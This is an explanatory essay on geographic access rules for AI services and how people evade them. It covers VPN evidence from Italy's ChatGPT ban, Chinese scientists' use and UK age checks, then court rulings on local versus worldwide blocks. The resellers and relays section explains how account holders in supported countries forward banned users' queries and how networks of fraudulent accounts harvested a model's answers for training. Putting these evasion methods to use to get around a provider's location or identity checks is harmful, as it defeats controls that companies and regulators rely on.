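Illinois banned AI therapy to protect people in Illinois, and a visitor from Ohio needs that protection as much as a resident does, so the right test is where the user is. Under this test, emigrants come under their new country's rules on the day they arrive. The test fails when the person harmed is somewhere other than the user, as with the photographs that Grok altered.

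Residence suits services that people pay for or depend on over months, since a short trip doesn't interrupt them. It is harder to verify, and some people, such as seasonal workers, have no single clear country of residence. Account country is mainly an easy substitute for residence. It is good enough for billing and tax but a poor basis for deciding what someone may read, because an emigrant can stay under the old country's rules for years without choosing to. WeChat, for example, applies rules based on the phone number used at registration.

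Ownership is a sensible test when the worry is who can give a company orders. A company can't change the result by moving staff or offices abroad, which is the point of the rule, but its employees bear the consequences of a shareholding they have no say in.

Nationality is the hardest link to defend, though there is a serious argument for using it. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens as well as organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so Anthropic's reasoning about Chinese companies seems to extend to Chinese people. But a company has assets and managers in China that the state can reach, while an emigrant may have only relatives there. A nationality rule also treats a dissident who fled the state the same as someone who works for it.

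Citizenship is also the slowest link to change. The engineer can leave Texas in a day and move her Apple account to France once she has a French payment card. She can escape the ownership rule by changing jobs. To escape a rule about Chinese citizens, she would need to become a French citizen. She would normally have to live in France for five years before applying, and she would lose her Chinese nationality when she became French.

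## VPNs: who gets around the rules and what enforcement costs

The engineer from Shanghai could also get around these rules with a VPN or a friend's account. How many people do so depends on how much they want the service, how much trouble it takes, and how good the alternatives are. Nobody can count them directly, because the tools hide users' locations. Researchers instead look for indirect evidence, such as searches for VPNs, daily users of VPN apps, or writing that shows signs of a tool its authors were not supposed to have.

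### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is a good test of how quickly users react, because it began on a known date and took away a service people were already using. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared Italy with other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs jumped on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block. On Google's scale, where 100 marks a country's peak in the period, Italy was 52 points above the level they predicted from the other countries that day. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week.

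Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's IP address by passing traffic through several other computers. Ordinary use of Tor hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by about a tenth. The researchers think VPN searches fell back because people had found a way in, but people who gave up would also have stopped searching.

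The best-known figure about the ban comes from an earlier version of the same research. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two working days. That figure covered only the publication of finished software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity did not change significantly, and neither did any activity by users who listed no organisation.

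The 2024 paper replaced this one. It covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and the four after the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italians resolved fewer of the bug reports and other tasks listed in their projects. Users with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to correct its mistakes. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the ban affected output. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the ban.

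Evasion makes all these estimates hard to interpret. If a share c of Italian users kept using ChatGPT and lost nothing, then

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people who really lost access

If one user in five got around the ban, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a real fall of about 10.9% among the rest. If half did, it would mean 17.4%. Nobody can make this correction because the true share is unknown. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, which would have limited circumvention in offices, and that GitHub's own AI coding assistant remained available throughout, so programmers could obey the ban and still have AI help.

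### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries, and early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a supported country to open an account. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether this kept scientists out. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, and ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them.

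By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. It also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers written before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake, but that error rate is too low to explain the gap. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. The gap opened before Baidu released China's first major legal chatbot to the general public at the end of August 2023. Over the whole study period, use in countries without access was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in a second group of fields that included physics, mathematics and computing.

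Chinese scientists might have wanted ChatGPT more because they publish in a foreign language. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the countries without access. They conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that scientists used ChatGPT despite it. More than 80% of the papers from countries without access came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours, and pressure to publish in English may be stronger in China than in South Korea. Chinese use might also have been even higher if OpenAI had served China.

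Scientists are also unusually able and motivated to get around a block, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. The task they measured, polishing an abstract, needs only a few minutes of access, which a friend abroad could provide. Using ChatGPT all day at work requires a more permanent arrangement.

### Free access that students did not use

The economists Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random group of them 18 months' free use of a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. The tool normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself, but many of the students still did not use it. The random assignment excluded students who already paid for such a tool. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2019.

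Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it. Among those who did, almost none spent time on the foreign news sites that China blocks. Fear of the authorities probably doesn't explain this, because a modest incentive changed the students' behaviour. For four months the researchers sent some of them newsletters about foreign news sites, along with quizzes that paid $2.50 for correct answers found on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the encouragement ended, these students still spent an average of 435% more time on foreign news sites. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves, at a discounted $4.50 a month.

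People who lose a service they already use, as Italians lost ChatGPT in April 2023, know what they are missing in a way that a student who has never read a foreign newspaper does not. Chen and Yang cite evidence that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many people got a tool to get around the block, then used it to visit Twitter for the first time. A provider that withdraws a feature people already use should therefore expect more evasion than one that never launched it in that country.

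The experiment concerned news and took place before ChatGPT existed, and students might have been keener on a chatbot that helps with coursework. But it explains how a block can still work when people can get around it. Chen and Yang quote a 2012 estimate that 1% to 8% of China's internet users regularly bought tools for doing so. They note that the government can disrupt these tools, and does so during the annual session of parliament, but tolerates them for most of the year, presumably because businesses need them.

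### Age checks in the United States and Britain

Laws on pornography provide the largest recent test in democracies. Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other American states have required adult sites to verify visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to compare states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. One of the country's two largest pornography sites complied and the other did not. Three months after a law passed, searches for the compliant site had fallen 51%, searches for the other had risen 48.1%, and searches for VPNs had risen 23.6%. A study by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches rose 47% in the first week and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

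These percentages start from different totals, so they don't show how many people chose each option. A search for "VPN" may also come from someone who has only read about the law. But the rise in searches for the non-compliant site points to an easier option than a VPN, which is using a provider that doesn't apply the rule. AI users can do the same by switching to another company's chatbot or downloading a model.

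From 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act required sites with pornography and certain other harmful material to use strong age checks. Ofcom estimated that VPN apps had about 650,000 daily users before that date and over 1.4 million in mid-August, according to The Independent. By November the number had fallen to 900,000, according to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). About two-thirds of the increase had disappeared within three months or so, although use remained well above its old level. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* explains that the data came from a company called Apptopia. Nobody knows how many of the new users were adults, or how many were using the apps to avoid age checks.

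Far more people seem to have taken the age check or stayed away from the sites than used a VPN to avoid it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, though one person may have taken several. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The true fall may be smaller, because the data missed people who had switched on a VPN before browsing.

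BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026. About 26% had used a VPN, and 10% said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location. Another method was more common: 24% had pretended to be older, usually by typing a false date of birth. More than half had chosen a site or app because it had no age check or an easy one. Children may not admit everything in a survey, particularly since most of them took this one after a parent handed over the device.

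The survey also shows that a service would be wrong about most children who use VPNs if it treated them all as evaders. Of the children who had used one, 22% wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, 30% wanted to keep their activity private, and 17% used it to watch British content while abroad.

### Casual users and determined ones

A person gets around a rule when access is worth more to them than the trouble of getting it. If v is the value of access to a given user and k is the cost of the obstacle, including money, time and risk, then

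share who escape = share of users for whom v > k

Making the rules harder to get around first stops the people who value access least. Half the Beijing students valued it so little that even a free tool with a one-minute set-up was too much trouble. A scientist with a paper to submit in English valued it enough to get a foreign phone number. British VPN use is consistent with this explanation, since many of those who rushed to install an app in August had stopped using it by November.

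A small obstacle therefore suits a rule against casual misuse. X's geoblock on undressing people in photographs could work this way, if it covers every route to the tool, because many of the people who typed those requests did so on impulse, and any who don't bother to find a VPN will be stopped. The same obstacle does little against a foreign intelligence service or a company trying to copy a model, for whom v may be millions of dollars. Adding more obstacles leaves a more determined group of evaders and burdens everyone who has to pass the checks.

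### Resold accounts and relays

Many people are determined to use American companies' most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. The Chinese state also blocks the companies' websites on the mainland, so users there face two barriers. In Hong Kong, the main obstacle is the companies' own restrictions.

A trade in access to ChatGPT began soon after its release. Bao and colleagues describe sellers of approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable IP addresses, as well as people who ran relay servers. In July 2024 OpenAI did more to block API traffic from unsupported countries, but the trade continued. In 2026 WIRED and the Financial Times reported on resold accounts and relayed access to American models.

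A relay defeats most of providers' location checks. The reseller holds accounts in a supported country and forwards its customers' questions from there, so the IP address, payment card and phone number all correctly place the account holder in a permitted location. The provider can detect the arrangement only from behaviour, for example when one account asks about tax law, school essays and Java code at all hours. Customers also take a risk, because the reseller can read everything they type and they cannot easily tell whether the answers come from the model they paid for.

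Anthropic's ownership rule had barred access through subsidiaries abroad, but in February 2026 the company reported evasion on a much larger scale. It said three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a frequent user could reach in a few months. Anthropic said one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

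The count and the attribution both come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for American export controls on chips. But the mixing of traffic, if Anthropic described it correctly, makes enforcement harder. A provider that shuts down such a network also cuts off people who pose far less risk, such as a student in Chengdu who broke the rules by buying access to improve her English.

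### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a selfie. The direct cost of such checks is probably low. Ofcom found that companies buying age checks from outside suppliers paid a median of about £0.06 per check, or about £60,000 per million people. Some companies that built their own systems spent between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of pounds a year worldwide. Some small services said even the bought checks were hard to afford, and some respondents linked the costs to decisions to block British users.

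Most of the cost of identity checks comes from people who refuse them. Adult sites lost visitors after checks began, and several companies told Ofcom that their revenue had fallen as a result. Chatbot customers may be less embarrassed to identify themselves than visitors to pornography sites, so a chatbot company would probably lose a smaller share. But chatbot records can include medical worries and draft resignation letters, and some people will not want their passport linked to them.

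An identity check confirms who opened an account, not where it is used, and a reseller can pay someone to pass the check and hand over the login. The best argument for checking anyway is that it makes large operations expensive. If each verified identity cost a reseller $50, one person buying one account would pay a little more, while a network of 24,000 accounts would need $1.2 million and 24,000 willing people. That would ruin a small reseller, though a large AI company could afford it, and finding the people might be harder than finding the money.

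### Bans, appeals and mistakes

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its transparency report. About 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, and about 10.6% of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover violations of every kind and don't show how many bans were for use from unsupported places.

Anthropic admitted 42,000 mistaken bans, or about 230 a day. If the accounts that never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those that did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, because automated accounts and people who know they broke the rules rarely appeal. But the 42,000 figure leaves out innocent people who didn't appeal, perhaps because they opened an account with another company instead, and any whose appeals Anthropic wrongly rejected.

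Bans cost the company money too. Anthropic reported in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers it later found to be in breach of its rules. This figure also covers every kind of breach. Many violators were therefore paying customers, and a company that looks harder for them gives up income. That is some evidence against the suspicion that providers ban people carelessly because it costs them nothing. The lost income also gives providers a reason to look less hard when no government is watching.

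The public has little information about why particular people lose their accounts. Many Claude users reported bans in autumn 2026, and the Russian passport holders' explanation remains unconfirmed, as do the guesses of users whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI deactivated in November. Someone in Moscow who bought a resold account, paid with a stranger's card and connected through a crowded VPN has given the provider several reasons to act, and can't easily tell which one led to the ban. People who did the same and kept their accounts have no reason to post about it, so forum complaints can make a rare trigger look like a policy.

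### How strict a provider should be

Providers have good reasons to enforce location rules strictly. A company facing the threat of criminal penalties, as Anthropic was in June 2026, will prefer losing some honest customers to letting prohibited users in. Even one user who evades the rules can do great harm if that user is a rival copying the model or a military planner. If a provider ignored obvious evasion, its published list of supported countries would be meaningless.

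Strict checks work worst on the users with the most money and patience. They most reliably stop people who can't or won't put effort into getting back in. In a hypothetical service with five million users, blocking every VPN user would stop eight innocent people for every evader. Someone wrongly banned may lose saved conversations, unfinished work and a tool their job depends on. Emigrants and frequent travellers face a higher risk of this.

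The evidence supports treating networks of accounts more strictly than individual users. Thousands of accounts that share payment details and send similar prompts are strong evidence of an organised operation, and few innocent people will fit that pattern. One foreign IP address is weak evidence, so asking for more proof is a better first response than a ban. Where the law bans all use from a country, the provider has less discretion, but it can still suspend access during a trip instead of deleting the account.

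Giving a reason for each ban would also help, but resellers could use a precise explanation to avoid future bans. A provider could name the type of violation without revealing how it was detected. A customer in Tbilisi who learns that Anthropic thinks she is in Russia can send a rental contract with her appeal, but if the notice says only that she broke the terms, she has to guess which one.

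## How far a court order reaches and how tight a block must be

A provider that decides how strictly to enforce a local rule is partly guessing what a court would accept. A court may order it to remove something worldwide or only to block it for users in one country. The only sure way to stop every VPN user in Australia from seeing a post is to hide it from everyone, so a court that requires a local block nobody can get around is in effect ordering worldwide removal.

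### Rules, judgments and enforcement

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules, to judge whether someone has broken them, and to enforce the judgment, for example by seizing money. The power to make rules reaches furthest, because a state may forbid some things that people do abroad. Its courts can often judge a foreign company that does business in the country, but its officials may not act on another state's territory without permission. In *LICRA v. Yahoo!*, a French judge applied a French rule to Yahoo, but France would have needed an American court's help to collect the fine in California.

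A company's exposure to a court order therefore depends on what offices and assets it has in the country. An AI company with an office and a bank account in Paris has to take a French judgment seriously, while a company with neither can often ignore it. France can then order French internet providers to block the service.

A state also needs some link to what happens abroad before it may make rules about it. The plainest link is territory, which applies when the user, the company or its servers are in the country. Under the effects principle, a state may also act against something done elsewhere that causes substantial harm at home. Ireland, for example, may act when a user in Texas has a chatbot make a fake nude picture of a woman in Dublin. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The US order of June 2026, which shut out foreign nationals, relied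 largely on this power to bind Anthropic, an American company.

A state may also regulate a foreign company that targets its market. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers a company with no European office if it evidently intends to offer goods or services to people in the EU. A Brazilian chatbot doesn't come under the GDPR just because a student in Lisbon finds it, but it probably does if it advertises in Portugal and charges in euros. Blocking users in Portugal would be useful evidence that the company isn't targeting them.

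### Google v. Equustek

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. It accused a distributor, Datalink, of putting its trade secrets into a rival product. Datalink disobeyed several Canadian court orders in 2012, left the country and went on selling online. Google removed more than 300 Datalink websites from its search results on google.ca, but Datalink kept putting up new pages, and most of its sales were outside Canada. In June 2014 a British Columbia court ordered Google to remove Datalink's sites from its results worldwide.

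Canada's Supreme Court upheld the worldwide de-indexing order against Google in June 2017 by seven votes to two. The provincial court had power over Google because the company did business in the province (Smart & Biggar, *Supreme Court of Canada states the Internet has no borders*). The majority reasoned that a court with that power can control a company's conduct anywhere if the order would otherwise fail (Sookman, 2017, *Worldwide de-indexing order against Google upheld by Supreme Court of Canada*). If Google had blocked Datalink only in Canada, foreign buyers would still have found it, and so would Canadians who used another version of Google. Google warned that obeying the order might break other countries' laws, but the majority called this theoretical and invited Google to return with evidence if a real conflict arose.

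According to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the two dissenters thought the order was temporary only in name, because Equustek had no reason to go to trial once it had the order. They also thought the order was ineffective and that Equustek had other remedies.

Google then went to court in California. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally barred enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. He relied on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish, and did not decide whether the order also violated the First Amendment or comity. Equustek filed no opposition, so nobody argued against Google.

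Google took this ruling back to British Columbia and asked the court to change its order. The court refused, according to *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. The American ruling prevented enforcement of the order through American courts, but it did not limit a Canadian court's power over a company that does business in Canada.

An AI company might not get even the protection Google got in California. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, such as Datalink's web pages, but a chatbot writes its own answers. A company resisting a foreign order about those answers would probably have to rely on the First Amendment, which Davila did not address.

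### Google v. CNIL and Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook

The French data-protection authority, CNIL, wanted the same reach. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. In May 2015 CNIL told Google to drop such links from every version of its search engine, but Google dropped them only from its European versions. Google later offered to hide them from anyone with an IP address in the requester's home country, whichever version they used. CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

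In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law did not require Google to remove links from search results worldwide. The court agreed that a link seen outside Europe can have immediate and substantial effects on a person inside it, and that the EU could therefore pass a law requiring removal everywhere (paragraphs 57 and 58). But many countries don't recognise a right to have such links removed, and the court found no sign that EU legislators had chosen to extend the right to them (paragraphs 59 to 62). Google had to remove the links for users in all EU countries, and national authorities could still consider ordering wider removal because EU law did not forbid it.

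Nine days later the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) that EU law allows a national court to order a post removed worldwide, within the limits of international law. Facebook had refused requests from Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the Greens in the Austrian parliament, to delete a 2016 post that anyone in the world could read. In it, a user shared an article about the party's support for a minimum income for refugees and added insults that an Austrian court found defamatory. Woods (2019), a professor of internet law, traces the ruling to the EU's directive on online services, which sets no territorial limit on such orders.

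The two rulings are compatible because the judges decided what EU law requires in the CNIL case and what it permits in the Facebook case. Neither ruling settles how far international law lets an Austrian judge control what people in Argentina can read.

### eSafety Commissioner v. X Corp

On 15 April 2024 a man stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney suburb. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. Other platforms deleted the video altogether. X hid the posts from Australian IP addresses, but according to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*, people in Australia could still open about 60 of them with a VPN. The Commissioner asked the court to make X hide the posts from everyone.

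In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary order on 22 April but refused to extend it on 13 May. He held that the law protects everyone physically in Australia, including people with foreign IP addresses (paragraph 44), whom X's block did not cover. But he found that Australia could not reasonably demand worldwide removal of the video, because the Commissioner would control what people in every other country could see on social media (paragraph 50). Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce such an order, and the video was also available on other sites.

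The ruling was provisional. Two weeks later the Commissioner proposed a narrower remedy, under which X would hide the posts from users who appeared to be on a VPN, according to iTnews' *eSafety wants X to block VPN users from seeing stabbing video*. She dropped the case in June, so no judge decided whether hiding the posts from those users was a reasonable step.

The Canadian and Australian results differ partly because of who had to prove that other countries would object. Canada's judges expected Google to produce evidence of a conflict. Kennett presumed that other governments decide what their own people may see, and he thought only a clear statement from the Australian parliament could override that presumption. The subject matter also helped Equustek, since few countries defend a shop that sells products made with stolen trade secrets, but many allow news footage of an attack.

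Sookman argues that without worldwide orders, a victim would have to sue in every country where a search engine operates. His law firm represented music and publishing groups that intervened in the case. An article by Inforrm (2017), a media-law blog, argues instead that judges should be more careful with national orders online, because speech crosses borders so easily there that an order affects more foreigners than it would offline. Kennett recorded a similar worry that governments with less benign purposes could also use such a power.

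### Anne Frank's manuscripts

If a court orders only a local block, the provider needs to know how many ways around the block it may leave open. The most detailed answer is in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 9 July 2026.

Copyright in Anne Frank's writings has expired in Belgium and many other countries, but some of the writings remain protected in the Netherlands until 2037. This is because the Dutch kept their older, longer term for works published after an author's death, and parts of the manuscripts were first published in 1986. The Anne Frank Fonds, a foundation her father set up, owns the copyright. In September 2021 the Anne Frank Stichting, which runs the museum in Amsterdam, and two scholarly bodies put a free edition of the manuscripts online through a Belgian site. The site blocked Dutch IP addresses and required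 other visitors to declare, by clicking a button, that they were in a country where the copyright had expired.

The edition was in Dutch, so readers in the Netherlands were its natural audience, and they could reach it with a VPN. The Fonds argued that the site was therefore publishing the work in the Netherlands without permission. Two Dutch courts refused to order an immediate ban, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret EU law.

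EU copyright law lets an owner control any "communication to the public", so the case depended on whether Dutch readers were part of the site's public. In earlier cases the court had held that owners who use effective technical barriers show that they are addressing only the people they let in. Applying this reasoning, the court held that a publisher using a work that is free of copyright in one country and protected in another must use effective measures to keep out users in the country where it is protected (paragraph 42). If the publisher does so, those users are not part of its public, and it has not infringed the copyright there (paragraph 55).

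A block's effectiveness "does not have to be absolute" (paragraph 46). A national court has to weigh the cost and practicality of the available measures, and how much each interferes with people doing nothing wrong. A geoblock would seem effective as long as it is "state of the art" (paragraph 49). The fact that people can get round it with a VPN can't be decisive "in itself and in all circumstances" (paragraph 51).

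The judges ruled this way mainly because of how a stricter rule would affect readers elsewhere. If every geoblock counted as ineffective because VPNs can bypass it, the Fonds could in practice stop free publication in Belgium, where it has no rights, and its copyright would gain "excessive territorial scope" (paragraph 52). According to Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough*, the longest national copyright term could then apply in effect across the EU. The publisher did not have to require a login either, because that would probably deprive people in Belgium of free access (paragraph 53).

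The declaration button did not count as an effective measure, because it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty (paragraph 54). Two of the experts in the Yahoo! case had recommended such a declaration. If a block is defective, the publisher is responsible, not the company whose VPN the reader used (paragraph 64). The judges described VPNs as lawful tools whose providers do not themselves give anyone access to the work (paragraphs 62 and 63).

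The judgment doesn't define "state of the art", and the Dutch Supreme Court still has to decide whether this site's block qualifies. The phrase could mean a good IP database, perhaps one that measures reply times instead of relying on what VPN companies declare. It could also include blocking known VPN servers. Requiring that seems harder to justify, because it would shut out Belgians who use a VPN for privacy, and under paragraph 46 courts must take such interference into account. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advised the judges, thought a publisher should be liable if it deliberately made its block easy to get round, according to TorrentFreak's *Adviser of EU's Highest Court Backs VPN Neutrality*.

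### Seriously discouraging users

In the CNIL case, the same court had required Google's measures to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links, or at least to have the effect of "seriously discouraging" them (paragraph 70). A user could reach a foreign version of Google without a VPN by changing the search settings, as the case note *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* explains.

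The two standards can lead to different results. Suppose most people in a country used a browser with a VPN switched on by default. A provider with the best IP database on the market could still discourage almost nobody, so its block would fail the CNIL standard. The block might pass under the Anne Frank ruling, although a judge could rely on the words "in all circumstances" to find that a block no longer works once evasion is normal. The table compares the standards from these cases.

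| Case | What the company had to do | How a VPN user affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| *LICRA v. Yahoo!* (2000) | Take "all necessary measures" to keep users in France from the pages | The experts accepted that a filter would miss people who hid their address |
| *Google v. CNIL* (2019) | Prevent access in the EU, or seriously discourage it | One user proves little, but easy and common evasion could show a breach |
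| *eSafety v. X* (2024) | Take all reasonable steps to keep the posts from everyone physically in Australia | The user counts as an escape, but X did not have to remove the posts worldwide |
| *Anne Frank Fonds* (2026) | Use an effective, state-of-the-art block | The user is outside the public that the publisher addresses |

### Applying the ruling to a chatbot

The Anne Frank ruling concerns a free website and one finished text. Its general idea, that a block can be reasonable even if some people get around it, suits any service that has to sort users by country, but several of its details fit a chatbot badly.

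A website that blocks Dutch visitors can fail only by misjudging where someone is. A chatbot that applies a Dutch rule to individual answers can also fail to recognise a forbidden answer. If a share e of users in the country escape the location check, and the classifier misses a share m of the forbidden answers it examines, then

share of forbidden answers that get through = e + (1 − e) × m

If each fault lets 5% through, the two together let 9.75% through. The judges had no reason to consider the second fault, but a court could still use the method in paragraph 46 to compare the classifier with others the company could afford, including how many lawful answers each would block.

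The judges in the Anne Frank case rejected logins because a login requirement would have ended anonymous free access to the manuscripts for Belgian readers. That reason is weaker for chatbots, most of which already require accounts, so a court might expect the company to check the account's country as well as the IP address. In the invented service with five million users, that check cut the number of people who escaped the block from 50,000 to 5,000 but wrongly blocked another 40,000, mostly emigrants and travellers. A judge who followed the Anne Frank reasoning would have to take those people into account too.

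Users also tell chatbots things they never tell a website. If a user with a Belgian IP address writes that she has just moved into a flat in Utrecht, the company has evidence that she is in the Netherlands. No court has said that a provider must use such evidence. A provider whose chatbot had responded to the remark could not easily claim ignorance, but a duty to search conversations for locations would intrude heavily on users' privacy and make only a few more blocks correct.

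The ruling on declarations affects companies that publish weights. Meta's licence for some Llama models excludes people who live in the EU, but only their honesty stops them from running a copy. Under the reasoning in paragraph 54, such a clause is not an effective technical measure.

The protection for VPN providers may not extend to people who resell access to AI models. A VPN company carries traffic without choosing the sites its customers visit, whereas a reseller opens accounts with the AI company and sells the answers to customers it knows the AI company has excluded. Reselling looks much more like the deliberate intervention to give others access that the judges describe in paragraph 30.

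Orders to remove copies would also be difficult to apply to chatbots. In the Facebook case, Austrian courts could order Facebook to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones if it did not have to assess the differences itself. Filtering software can find copies of a known insult, but a chatbot writes a new sentence each time. Its provider would almost always need a model to judge whether the new sentence means the same thing, which is the kind of assessment the judges wanted to spare Facebook.

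### Sexual deepfakes

Copyright law allows an imperfect block because each person who gets around it does little damage. If a hundred Dutch readers reach the manuscripts by VPN, the Fonds loses at most a hundred readers of a work that Belgians may lawfully read for free. But if one user makes a sexual picture of a classmate and sends it round the school, that single failure does her serious harm, even if the block fails only 1% of the time.

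Even with a tighter local block, someone in a country without a ban could still make the picture, as with Grok. The effects principle gives a country such as Ireland a reason to act against a company when people abroad use its tool to harm someone in Ireland. The EU's judges similarly accepted in the CNIL case that searches made abroad can harm a European.

The case for a geoblock is also weaker here than in the Anne Frank case, where the judges protected Belgian readers' access to a historical document. A court would have little reason to protect foreign users' access to a tool that undresses real people. An order to remove the tool worldwide would also meet less resistance abroad than an order about news footage. The United States, for example, made it a federal crime in 2025 to publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable adults without their consent. A worldwide order against an AI company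 is therefore easiest to justify when it requires the model to refuse requests to undress real people, whoever makes them, as the rival systems in Reuters' test already did.

The danger is that a government could use the same argument against a single picture mocking its king, claiming that it also harms an identifiable person at home. Canada's approach offers some protection because it lets the company show that other countries treat the material as legitimate speech, but this works only if the judge is independent.

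### Laws against VPNs and their users

A state that can't make a foreign company comply can still use its power over people and businesses at home. In August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the country's internet companies to block X, which had ignored orders to block accounts and had no legal representative in Brazil. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $8,900, for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. He first told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores too, but suspended that order within hours. X complied, and Brazilians regained access on 8 October.

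The fine can deter people even if the police rarely collect it. If the chance of being caught on a given day is one in 10,000, the expected cost is 89 cents a day, which is enough to put off someone who only wants to read football gossip. Politicians and journalists who post under their own names run a much higher risk, because their posts prove that they got around the block.

Other countries punish people for what they do with a VPN. In the United Arab Emirates, someone who hides their IP address to commit a crime faces prison or a fine of at least 500,000 dirhams, about $136,000. Russia has fined people since September 2025 for deliberately searching for material on its list of extremist content, including through a VPN. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to ban using VPNs to reach blocked sites and foreign streaming catalogues, but withdrew that part in December after protests.

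American legislators have mostly put the burden on websites and internet companies. In 2026 Utah tried to make adult sites potentially liable when minors use a VPN to get past an age check (Jones, 2026, *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*). This goes further than the Anne Frank standard, since a site could have an excellent location check and still risk liability. The safest response is to check the age of every visitor in every state, so one state's law affects people in the others. A Wisconsin bill of 2025 would have made adult sites refuse VPN connections, and a Michigan bill that year would have made internet providers block VPNs themselves.

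In Britain, the House of Lords voted in January 2026 to stop companies from supplying VPNs to children, and the government then consulted the public on age limits. At the end of October, Jones still described the British plans and many of the American ones as proposals.

A VPN ban can stop most people even if some evade it, just as a geoblock can, because many people, like the students in Chen and Yang's experiment, won't take even a little trouble to get around a block. Jones's title therefore overstates his case that such bans will fail. Carl Dong, who runs a VPN company, told him that anyone can set up a private VPN for $4 in ten minutes. Dong has a business to defend, but he is right about the technology, and even China has not eliminated VPNs. His other objection, that casual users who can no longer buy from a reputable company may turn to free VPNs that make their money by selling customers'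 browsing data, is harder to answer.

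## When two countries' laws give opposite commands

A good geoblock can keep a company out of legal trouble in one country, but it may not help if a second country orders the company to do the opposite. A true conflict occurs when obeying one country's law means breaking another's. True conflicts are less common than companies' complaints suggest, because often one country only permits what the other forbids.

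The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Several American states had accused insurance firms, some of them in London, of conspiring to restrict the cover available to American businesses. The London firms replied that British law allowed what they had done. The majority found no conflict, because British law did not require anything American law forbade. The table applies the distinction to AI.

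| How the laws relate | AI example | Can the provider obey both? |
|---|---|---|
| One forbids what the other permits | The EU bans tools that undress people in photographs, and another country has no such ban | Yes, even without a geofence |
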